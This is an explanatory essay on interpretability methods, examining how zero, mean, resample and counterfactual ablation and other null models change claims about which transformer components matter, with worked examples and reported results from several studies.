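# How the choice of null model shapes claims about how much a mechanism matters

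## Why the importance of a mechanism depends on a reference model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, and much of it tries to establish which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. A researcher who suspects that a part matters usually disables it and takes the resulting drop in performance as a measure of its importance. This measure compares the trained network with a version that lacks the part. The researcher has to build that version, which is called a null model. There are several ways to build one, and the choice can change which parts of the network look important.

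The term "null model" comes from statistical testing. A researcher picks a null hypothesis, usually the less interesting explanation, computes a statistic from the data, and asks how often a value at least that extreme would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If no formula gives the answer, the researcher can simulate many data sets that lack the process in question and see where the real data fall among them. The null model is the procedure that generates the simulated data. Ecologists took up the method after a dispute about island birds. In 1975 Jared Diamond proposed rules, based on competition between species, for which birds live together. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that each rule was a tautology, a triviality or what one would expect if species were distributed at random. Pascual-García (2021), in *Phylogenetic Core Groups*, credits their work with prompting ecologists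 to develop null models.

Ecologists can shuffle a table of species counts "at random" in many ways. They can hold each species' total fixed, or each site's total, or both, and each shuffle reflects a different guess about what nature would look like without competition. Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, examine a proposal with 14 such procedures and six statistics, giving 84 possible tests. They argue that no simple benchmark can be used to pick the best one, because communities can lack structure in many different ways. The choice has to be based mainly on knowledge of the ecological system.

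The same difficulty arises in machine learning with attribution methods, which score how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a medical reading, contributed to a network's prediction. One of them, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a baseline input, which represents the absence of information, to the real input. A feature's score is its difference from the baseline multiplied by the average slope of the network's output with respect to that feature along the way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows how much the scores depend on the baseline. The common choice is a vector of zeros, but a blood sugar of zero is fatal, so in a medical model zero is a poor stand-in for a missing reading. A patient whose blood sugar really was zero would also get a score of zero for that feature, because it matches the baseline. Similarly, if the baseline is a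 black image, black pixels always score zero, even when they make up the object in the picture. The article tries blurred images, random noise and real training images instead, but doesn't identify a best choice, since each carries its own assumption about what "missing" means.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the dispute over null models in interpretability concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding starts a running total at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it.

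A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The heads work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the stream's contents through a wide row of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model on which researchers still test many methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

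A component is any part whose importance one wants to measure, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the residual stream. Its activation is the value it outputs on a given input. The stream is a sum, so dropping a component's term sets that term to zero. Zero is a value like any other, as it was for blood sugar, and the later layers were trained on sums that included the term. Interpretability researchers replace an activation with zero or another value, which they call an ablation, to remove some or all of the information that the component carries about the input.

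Two measures of performance recur. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, 3.0 if one in twenty, and 10.8 if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the first model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. It is zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

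### Two formulas with a free term

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the usual measure of a component A's importance as a difference:

effect size = P(model without A) − P(model)

Here P is a measure such as loss, so a larger difference means more damage. The term on the right can be measured directly, but the term "model without A" depends on how that model is built. P must also be able to change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that GPT-2 small got every problem in a set of additions wrong, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy, although the probability of the right answer could still fall.

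The other common formula starts from the opposite end. A researcher keeps a small part of the network, disables everything else, and asks how much of the performance survives:

recovered fraction = (null loss − partial loss) / (null loss − full loss)

Researchers often score a circuit, the small set of components they credit with a task, by how much of the loss gap between a null model and the full model it recovers. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the partial model, which keeps only the circuit, has a loss of 3.3. If the null model, with everything disabled, has a loss of 12.0, the partial model recovers 8.7 of 9.0 nats, or 97%. If a less disruptive way of disabling components gives a null loss of 5.0, the same partial model recovers 1.7 of 2.0 nats, or 85%. The score drops because the same 0.3-nat shortfall is 15% of the smaller gap but only 3% of the larger one.

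A bad null model also hides differences between explanations. A worse partial model with a loss of 4.0 scores 89% against the null of 12.0, close to the better model's 97%, but only 50% against the null of 5.0. A loss of 12.0 is also worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, so part of the 97% reflects only that the partial model does better than a broken one.

### One component, three replacements

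The effect size changes just as easily, as a small example shows. Suppose a component outputs a single number, which is 2 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 1. The network's output is this number plus other terms that stay fixed, and the damage from an ablation is the squared distance between the new output and the original one. The other terms cancel, so the damage equals the squared difference between the replacement value and the component's original value.

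Suppose a value is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, so the squared gap is 4 on half the inputs and 16 on the rest, and the average damage is 10. Mean ablation replaces it with 3, which is always off by 1, so the damage is 1. Resample ablation replaces it with the value from another input, drawn at random. That value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so the average damage is 2.

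The general rule for a constant replacement r is

expected damage = (r − mean)² + variance

Suppose a component's output has mean 3 and variance 1, and we replace it with a constant r. The expected squared error is (3 − r)² + 1, which is 10 when r = 0 and reaches its minimum of 1 when r equals the mean. Li and Janson make the same point about any component whose output affects the rest of the model linearly, as long as error is measured by squared distance. Replacing the output with an independently resampled value gives an expected squared error of 2, twice the variance, because the resampled value's variance adds to the original's.

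Nine of the ten units of damage under zero ablation come from removing a constant, which carries no information about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study still uses zero ablation. It asks what happens when a group of heads is removed completely, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. That question is legitimate, but it differs from how much the component's response to the input matters, because one could store the constant 3 elsewhere in the network as a fixed offset and then delete the component with only 1 unit of damage.

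One might hope that the choice only stretches the scale and leaves the order of components alone. It does not. Take a second component with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4:

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean 0, variance 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first component matters two and a half times as much as the second under zero ablation, but the second matters four times as much as the first under mean ablation and resampling. In a real transformer the later layers are not linear, so the exact factor of two between mean ablation and resampling disappears, but the gaps between methods remain large. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that, for the median component, replacing its output with the least harmful constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero.

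### Four kinds of null model

In zero, mean and resample ablation, the researcher leaves the trained network unchanged except for a *replacement value* in one place. These methods suit the question of how much the model, with its current weights, uses the component. The choice of value narrows that question further. Counterfactual ablation also replaces a value, but takes the new one from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. This removes the component's information about the names and keeps its information about the sentence's structure. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the new value can still depend on the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total because their replacement values are independent of the input.

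If removing a component hurts a network's performance, removing other components might hurt it just as much. Checking this requires a *comparison set*, such as randomly chosen components of the same type. Huang picked the five heads of GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt a word-copying task, then tested them on fresh examples. Zeroing one of the five reduced performance by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five. Removing the five heads also appeared to hurt copying more than arithmetic, but that difference did not replicate in a larger run. The five heads are therefore unusually important compared with other heads, but perhaps not specifically for copying.

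The comparison set and the replacement value are separate choices, and sometimes only one affects the result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of disabling five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means. That 4.3-point gap is well within the spread between runs. Disabling five random heads lowered the score by only about 6 points.

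A comparison set can also be whole networks with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this test. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper warns that some findings that look large compared with chance are small compared with a randomised network. It asks researchers to report which null they used, since each fits a different question.

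With a *restricted architecture*, the researcher compares the model with one that could never have had the mechanism. The simplest case Elhage and colleagues describe is a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between tokens, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds patterns that link an earlier token to the present one and the next. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, developed in their models only with two or more attention layers. A one-layer model therefore indicates how well a model can predict text without induction. It does not directly show what would happen to a particular two-layer model if its induction heads failed, because that model learned to depend on them.

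A *retrained model* goes through training, or further training, with the mechanism removed or discouraged, which tests whether training needs the mechanism. Training can turn out not to need it even when the original model depends on it completely. The 2020 article on attribution baselines gives an example with inputs, in which two features carry nearly the same information and a model learns to use only one. The trained model fails when that feature is removed, but a new model trained on data without it learns to use the other feature and performs about as well. Researchers call the first result "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". For internal components, Li and Janson add that training a network to tolerate missing parts encourages it to spread its work over many of them, so each part looks less important than it was in the original network.

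### Changing the output and improving it

Even after the null model is chosen, P can measure either how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's, usually by KL divergence, or the loss on the true answers. Suppose the full model gives the right token and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each, and ablating a component changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats, so the component has a substantial effect on the output. But the loss on the true answer falls from 0.69 to 0.11, so the component was making the prediction worse on this input.

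Li and Janson measure distance from the model's own output. They imagine a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. An account that omits the noise can fully explain the model's success but not its behaviour. They also see a danger in scoring by true answers on a narrow task. A model may perform worse on that task in exchange for performing better on other text, and a search for the components that maximise the task score would discard the ones responsible for this tradeoff. They concede that scoring against the model's output and scoring against true answers may give very different results in practice.

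*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures both quantities in a one-layer transformer. It calls a connection's influence on the output "effectiveness" and its contribution to lowering the loss "helpfulness". It measures effectiveness for every direct connection between the model's inputs, internal features and outputs, and helpfulness for samples of these connections. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to any output token raises the score for "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training data, so whenever the connection changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths outweigh it.

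The two measures mostly agree at the extremes in this model. The most effective connections are overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. Between these extremes, the measures diverge. For one feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the most harmful connections are mixed in with helpful ones well into the high-effectiveness range, and the size of a connection's effect on the output doesn't show whether it is helpful or harmful.

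## Replacing a component's output with zero or with its average

Zero ablation removes the part of a component's output that is the same on every input, and mean ablation keeps it. Some networks depend heavily on that constant part, and in those networks the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about how much the component matters.

### What zero ablation removes

Because the residual stream is a sum, setting one head's output to zero has the same effect on the stream as removing the head. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this equivalence to shrink models. If zeroing a head does little harm on a task, they delete the head and its weights.

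To remove a single head, a researcher must zero its output before the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of all the heads in a layer into one vector for the stream. After the projection, every number in that vector can contain contributions from all the heads. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after the projection, which removes a little of every head instead of all of one. In GPT-2 small, the importance scores from this code had almost no correlation with those from zeroing before the projection (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

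Zeroing a component's output can do damage by removing a constant that later layers rely on. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and outputs 0 otherwise. Its input is the sum of a constant 3 from component A and a signal from component B, which is either 1 or −1, so the neuron outputs 1 or 0 depending on B. Setting A's output to zero leaves an input of 1 or −1, and the neuron always outputs 0. The network has lost B's signal, but a researcher using this test would attribute the damage to A, even though A's output never varied.

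Zeroing also changes the scale of everything else in the stream, because a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. In Llama models this measure is the root mean square, which is proportional to the vector's length. For example, a vector with two entries, 8 and 6, has length 10. Setting the 8 to zero reduces the length to 6, so the remaining entry comes out of normalisation 1.67 times as large as before.

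Later layers may never have received such inputs in training, and their response to unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to what they normally do. Some of the measured damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of what the head computed. Huang lists this as a limitation of the GPT-2 results, which were not checked with mean ablation.

### What mean ablation keeps

García-Carrasco and colleagues describe mean ablation as replacing an attention head with a bias, a fixed vector that the model adds regardless of the text. A head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, and the bias that replaces it has 768 numbers for each position in the text.

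In the neuron example, A's average is 3, so mean ablation still lets B's signal through and A's measured importance is zero. But whether a signal counts as constant depends on the inputs used to compute the average. If a head signals that a prompt is about arithmetic, and all the prompts used are about arithmetic, the signal is part of the average and mean ablation preserves it. Over mixed text, the signal would vary and mean ablation would remove it.

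### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest case of a constant that a model cannot do without. It reports that a few numbers in the residual streams of many language models are far larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, the largest was about 2,600 and the median about 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at one layer were this extreme. They always appeared in the same two coordinates of the stream, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

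Sun and colleagues changed only these numbers, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They set the numbers either to zero or to their averages over 100 sequences from a public training corpus. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on text from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

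| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |

Replacing the activations under study with zeros cut the 7B model's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, while replacing them with their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

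These activations are essential, because the model collapses without them, but they carry almost no information about the input, because their values barely change from one text to the next. Similarly, the 32 in the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same at every temperature, but every answer is wrong without it. However, Sun and colleagues fixed the values only where massive activations already occurred. In Llama-2-7B, some of those places depend on the text, since the first full stop can come early or late. Their test shows that the activations' exact sizes don't matter, but it did not remove the information in their locations.

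The constant seems to matter mainly through attention. In the layers after the massive activations appear, heads attend mostly to the tokens that carry them, and what the heads copy from those tokens is nearly the same everywhere. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so if these tokens receive less weight, other tokens receive more, and the heads presumably start copying content that they would normally ignore. Normalisation probably adds to the damage. In Llama-2-13B, both massive values are on the first token, at about −1,278 and −788, and the next largest value anywhere is about 51. Without the two values, normalisation would make that token's other values several times larger.

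*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations arise at one layer and that the residual connections carry them forward, so a single intervention is enough to cause all this.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. Zeroing turned out to be catastrophic in some and nearly harmless in others:

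| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that predicts which models will collapse. Even the two models from the Gemma 2 family differ greatly. The measured size of a collapse also varies between studies. For Llama-2-7B, Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,977 after zeroing, where Sun and colleagues had reported infinity. One difference between the set-ups is that Owen and colleagues put the usual beginning-of-text marker before each input.

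The explanation that massive activations act as stored biases fits some models better than others. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with explicit biases added to its attention layers, it did not develop massive activations. Owen and colleagues reproduced this result in GPT-2, but when they made the same change to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its largest activation stayed at around 1,500.

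### When the two methods agree

In the earlier calculation for a single linear component, zero ablation cost the squared mean plus the variance, and mean ablation only the variance. Dividing one by the other gives a rule for how far the methods will diverge:

damage from zero / damage from mean = 1 + (mean / standard deviation)²

The gap therefore grows with the square of the mean relative to the spread. For a component that outputs a vector, the squared length of the average vector takes the place of the squared mean, and the sum of the variances of its entries takes the place of the variance. Applying the formula to the means and standard deviations that Sun and colleagues measured gives very different ratios for different activations:

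| Activation | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Llama-2-13B | −1,277.5 | 14.6 | about 7,700 |
| Largest in Llama-2-7B | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | about 330 |
| Median-sized in Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 0.3 | about 1.4 |

Real networks are not linear, so these ratios don't predict perplexities. They also don't show how large either kind of damage is. Removing even a large constant does little harm if later layers make little use of it, which may be why zeroing barely affected Falcon-2-11B.

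When the mean is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same operation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, 2024) found that most of the individual numbers inside attention heads, before the output projection, cluster symmetrically around zero. They then ablated a random half of these numbers. Mistral-7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros and to 49.7% with means. In a vision model, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with both methods.

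Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, report a similar agreement for weights, the numbers a network learns in training and then keeps fixed. They damaged small language models by zeroing parts of their weight matrices, and compared the resulting errors with the symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment that can follow brain damage. To check whether the choice of zero mattered, they replaced 75% or 100% of the weights in selected matrices of Gemma-3-1B with the average of the whole matrix. The replacement values were 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. By the formula, the two kinds of damage to the weights should differ by about four parts in a million. The KL divergence from the intact model typically differed by about 2% between the two.

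The two replacements did similar amounts of damage but did not produce the same text. When Roll and colleagues compared simple features of the generated text on a standardised scale, outputs under the two replacements were 1.37 units apart on average, more than the 1.16 units between zeroing an attention matrix and zeroing MLP matrices. Averages taken separately for each row or column of a matrix matched the results of zeroing less closely, with typical differences in KL divergence of about 17% and 55% respectively.

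Averaging weights is different from averaging activations. If nearly all the numbers in a matrix become tiny, its output does too, so both replacements come close to zero ablation of the output. Weights that average zero can still produce an output with a large average. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1, whose inputs are always 5 and 2, always outputs 3. The experiment supports the rule about means and spreads, but it doesn't show that zero ablation of a head or an MLP block is safe.

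### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

Whether a component appears to drive a mechanism can also depend on the choice between zero and the mean. In May 2026 an independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE is a network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, the kind of pattern that induction heads use.

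To find the source of the feature, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time, on 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeated token, and measured how much the feature's activity changed:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but replacing the output of any of these heads with its mean does not reduce the feature. Another feature in the same SAE fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6.

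Head 3 may still contribute to the feature. The researcher computed the averages over the same kind of sequences that the test used, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals a repeated token on every such sequence, the signal is part of its average, and mean ablation can leave it in place. The result is evidence against the idea that *differences* in head 3's output between sequences drive the feature. An average over text without repetitions would help to separate these possibilities. Many heads might also each contribute a little, or other heads might compensate when one is ablated.

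The evidence is also limited to one model and one layer, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The researcher did not try resample ablation.

### Which inputs and positions to average over

The position of a token matters as much as the choice of text. In Llama-2-7B, one coordinate has a value of 2,557 on the first token. If a researcher averaged that coordinate over all 4,096 positions of a long text, this value would contribute only 0.6 to the average. Replacing 2,557 with that average would be almost the same as replacing it with zero, and would presumably cause the same collapse. Owen and colleagues avoided the problem by computing separate averages for the first token and for later ones.

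In studies of narrow tasks, researchers usually average a component's output separately at each position. This works best if the prompts share a template. García-Carrasco and colleagues use prompts such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", which the model should complete with "O". Every prompt has the same layout, so a given position always has the same role, and the average there keeps information about the layout but not about the particular words. However, the ablated model then has the template built into it and may not work on a sentence with a different layout.

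Open-ended text has no such alignment. *Thinking Sparks!* reports a pilot test of a small reasoning model on problems from a mathematics competition. Mean ablation of five heads that the study had linked to reasoning lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five heads from the original model's circuit. The paper attributes the similar drops to averaging over prompts that vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, and it uses zero ablation instead. That explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't confirm it, because the two groups' responses to the input may matter about equally. Zero ablation separates the groups better, but that does not show that it is more accurate.

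Even a well-chosen average can be a value that the component never produces. Pochinkov and colleagues found that a minority of the numbers inside attention heads have distributions with two separate peaks, so the mean can fall in the gap between them. If there are two equal peaks at −1 and 1, the mean is zero, and zero ablation and mean ablation insert the same atypical value. The same problem occurs with vectors. If a head writes one of 100 names, and represents each by a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, the average of these vectors is a tenth as long as each one and does not represent any name. Mean ablation can therefore also change the scale of the input to normalisation.

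Pochinkov and colleagues suggest replacing outputs with their most common value instead of their mean, though no single constant was best throughout. With half of the numbers ablated, Mistral-7B had 51.3% accuracy using the most common value and 49.7% using the mean. But with 90% ablated in RoBERTa, an older language model, accuracy was 6.4% using the most common value and 11.2% using zero.

### The case for zero and the case for the mean

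Zero ablation requires no averaging set, so two researchers who zero the same head in the same model run the same experiment. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes zero ablation as a clear test of necessity. It also suits a researcher who wants to know how to build a behaviour from nothing, because a working network needs constant signals as well as varying ones, and mean ablation leaves the constant ones in place.

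García-Carrasco and colleagues ablated a model's components one by one and kept those whose ablation changed its predictions by more than a set threshold. On the acronym task, mean ablation let them cut the model by a third, leaving two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, with 100% accuracy. With zero ablation, they could cut only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. The models pruned with zero ablation were also less similar to the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to heads that support the circuit without belonging to it, for example by passing on information about position. Anyone rebuilding the behaviour would still need to provide that support.

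Mean ablation is better than zero ablation for finding components that respond to the input in ways that affect the answer. On the name-completion task, Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces only the information about the names. The rank correlation was 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Zero ablation can also mislead researchers about what a behaviour needs. Suppose one component always adds 5 to the stream and another always subtracts 5. Zeroing either one alone may severely harm the model's performance, so both look essential. Zeroing both together leaves the input to later layers unchanged, and a network built from scratch could omit both. To learn what the behaviour requires, a researcher has to zero components in groups as well as one at a time.

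## Replacing a component's output with a value from another input, or with noise

Zero and mean ablation can insert a value that the component never produces. A researcher can avoid this by using the component's output on a different input as the replacement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the use of all three methods in earlier projects.

### Resample ablation

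To apply resample ablation to an attention head, a researcher runs the model on a second input, drawn at random from a stated set of texts, and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original input, replaces the head's output with the saved one, lets the later layers compute as usual and records the change in loss. This change can vary with the second input, so the researcher repeats the procedure with many second inputs and averages the results.

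Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* bases its argument for this method on what people mean when they say that a component doesn't matter for a behaviour. They usually mean that the component's output carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network never uses the output. If the network never used it, one could replace it with enormous numbers and nothing would change. The behaviour may still depend on the output having its usual average and spread. Resampling preserves both and breaks only the link between the output and the current input.

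A value taken from another input carries information about that input, which can itself disrupt the network's answer. Suppose two components each output 1 if the answer to a question is yes and −1 if it is no, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. If the answer is yes, the sum is 2. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, each component's mean is 0, so mean ablation of one component leaves a sum of 1 and the network still answers correctly. Resampling inserts −1 half the time. The sum is then 0 and the network gives no answer, although the other component still carries the information needed.

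A large effect under resampling is therefore ambiguous, because either missing or contradictory information can cause it. A small effect is easier to interpret, because it means the network did well even with false information in place of the component's own.

Resampling also doesn't guarantee that the network stays in a state it would reach on a real input. The head does produce the inserted output on some input, but the residual stream adds it to the outputs of other heads, which still reflect the original input, and the network may never produce that sum on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple version of this. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both states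 are on the edge of the disc, but the combination (1, 1) is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, some combination falls outside every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the network may then give the expected answer through that pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and examined interventions that had switched the model's answer as intended, for example from "he" to "she". They tried to identify the interventions that relied on a planted pathway by measuring how far the altered state was from the nearest natural one. On the pronoun task, this measure did worse than chance in every model.

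The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on one grammar task. That method searches for a direction to swap while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information, so it is more likely to rely on abnormal routes. The check can miss abnormal combinations of neurons if each neuron stays within its normal range.

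### Successor heads: a case of agreement

Resampling and mean ablation sometimes support the same conclusion. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue ordered sequences. When the head attends to "Monday", for example, it raises the score of "Tuesday". They ablated the head on 128 passages of ordinary text, found the tokens on which the loss rose, and calculated how much of the total rise came from tokens that were the next item in a sequence.

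The head can affect the prediction directly, through its own term in the final sum, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Gould and colleagues measured each route separately, and then both together:

| Route | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Both | 27% | 30% |

The choice of route affects the result far more than the choice of replacement. With both replacements, the head on the indirect route also appears to help more in predicting items further along a sequence, such as "third" after "first", than in predicting the next item (12% and 11% of the rise in loss).

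These figures are shares of the damage, so they would stay the same if resampling did twice as much damage as mean ablation on every token. The experiment supports the account of what the head does, but not a particular estimate of how much it matters. It also covers only one head in one model.

### Matched prompts

Counterfactual ablation replaces only a chosen part of what a component conveys about the original input, whereas using a random second input replaces all of it. For example, GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the components that carry the names, a researcher runs the model on the same sentence with Alice in place of John and Bob in place of Mary, saves each component's output, and inserts these outputs into the original run one component at a time. A component that responds only to the grammar gives about the same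 output on both sentences, so swapping its output changes little.

Other alternatives to the same prompt isolate other information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, list several, including these:

| First two names | Name in second sentence | Expected answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | John | Mary | Nothing (original) |
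| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob | The names |
| Mary, John | Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary | Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| John, Mary | Alice | Unclear | Whether a name is repeated |

Anything the two prompts share stays intact, so the choice of pair determines what counts as the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking a model which country Angela Merkel leads and pairing that prompt with one about Joe Biden. This comparison finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that recognise political leaders in general or make the model answer with a country, although the model may need these just as much.

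In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of which names to alter in the name-completion task affected which heads their method identified. Earlier researchers had identified three main "name mover" heads, which copy the answer into the prediction. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they altered only the repeated name in the second sentence. When they instead altered the two names in the first sentence, almost every version of their method found all three.

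The main objection to counterfactual ablation is that the inserted value still carries information about the original sentence's length, grammar and topic. A head that signals "a name comes next" would therefore have no measured effect, even if the model couldn't do the task without it.

The content that the two prompts share keeps the rest of the computation coherent. If the replacement came from a recipe, one head would carry information about cooking while the others carried information about two people in a shop. The measured damage would then include the effects of this mismatch as well as the loss of the names. With a matched prompt, the only remaining conflict is over the names, where the altered head now pushes the prediction towards Bob while other heads push it towards Mary.

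The objection and the reply apply to different questions. Counterfactual ablation is suited to studying how the model uses the names, but it can't measure everything the head contributes.

A second limitation is that many texts have no obvious matched alternative. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), takes its pairs from the preferred and rejected answers in preference data. These pairs are convenient but less controlled than swapped names, because two answers to the same question can differ in many ways. *reward-lens* reserves zero ablation for cases with no such pair, and warns that it takes the model off-distribution.

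### Damaging a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can use a matched pair of prompts, the original (clean) and the altered (corrupted), in two directions. Noising damages a clean run by inserting a component's output from the corrupted run, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising restores part of a corrupted run by inserting a component's output from the clean run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Interpretability researchers use these names even when they add no random noise.

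The two directions can rank components in opposite orders. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe a toy network whose output is the sum of two logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Suppose that two components feed each gate, and that all four output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The network's output is then 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing one component at a time gives:

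| Component | Damaged in the clean run | Restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either input to the AND gate | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Either input to the OR gate | 2 → 2 | 0 → 1 |

Damaging one input at a time identifies the inputs to the AND gate, because the gate fails if either is missing. It misses the inputs to the OR gate, because either one is enough. Restoring one input at a time identifies the inputs to the OR gate but misses those to the AND gate, which needs both. Zero and mean ablation also damage a clean run, so they too miss components that can replace each other.

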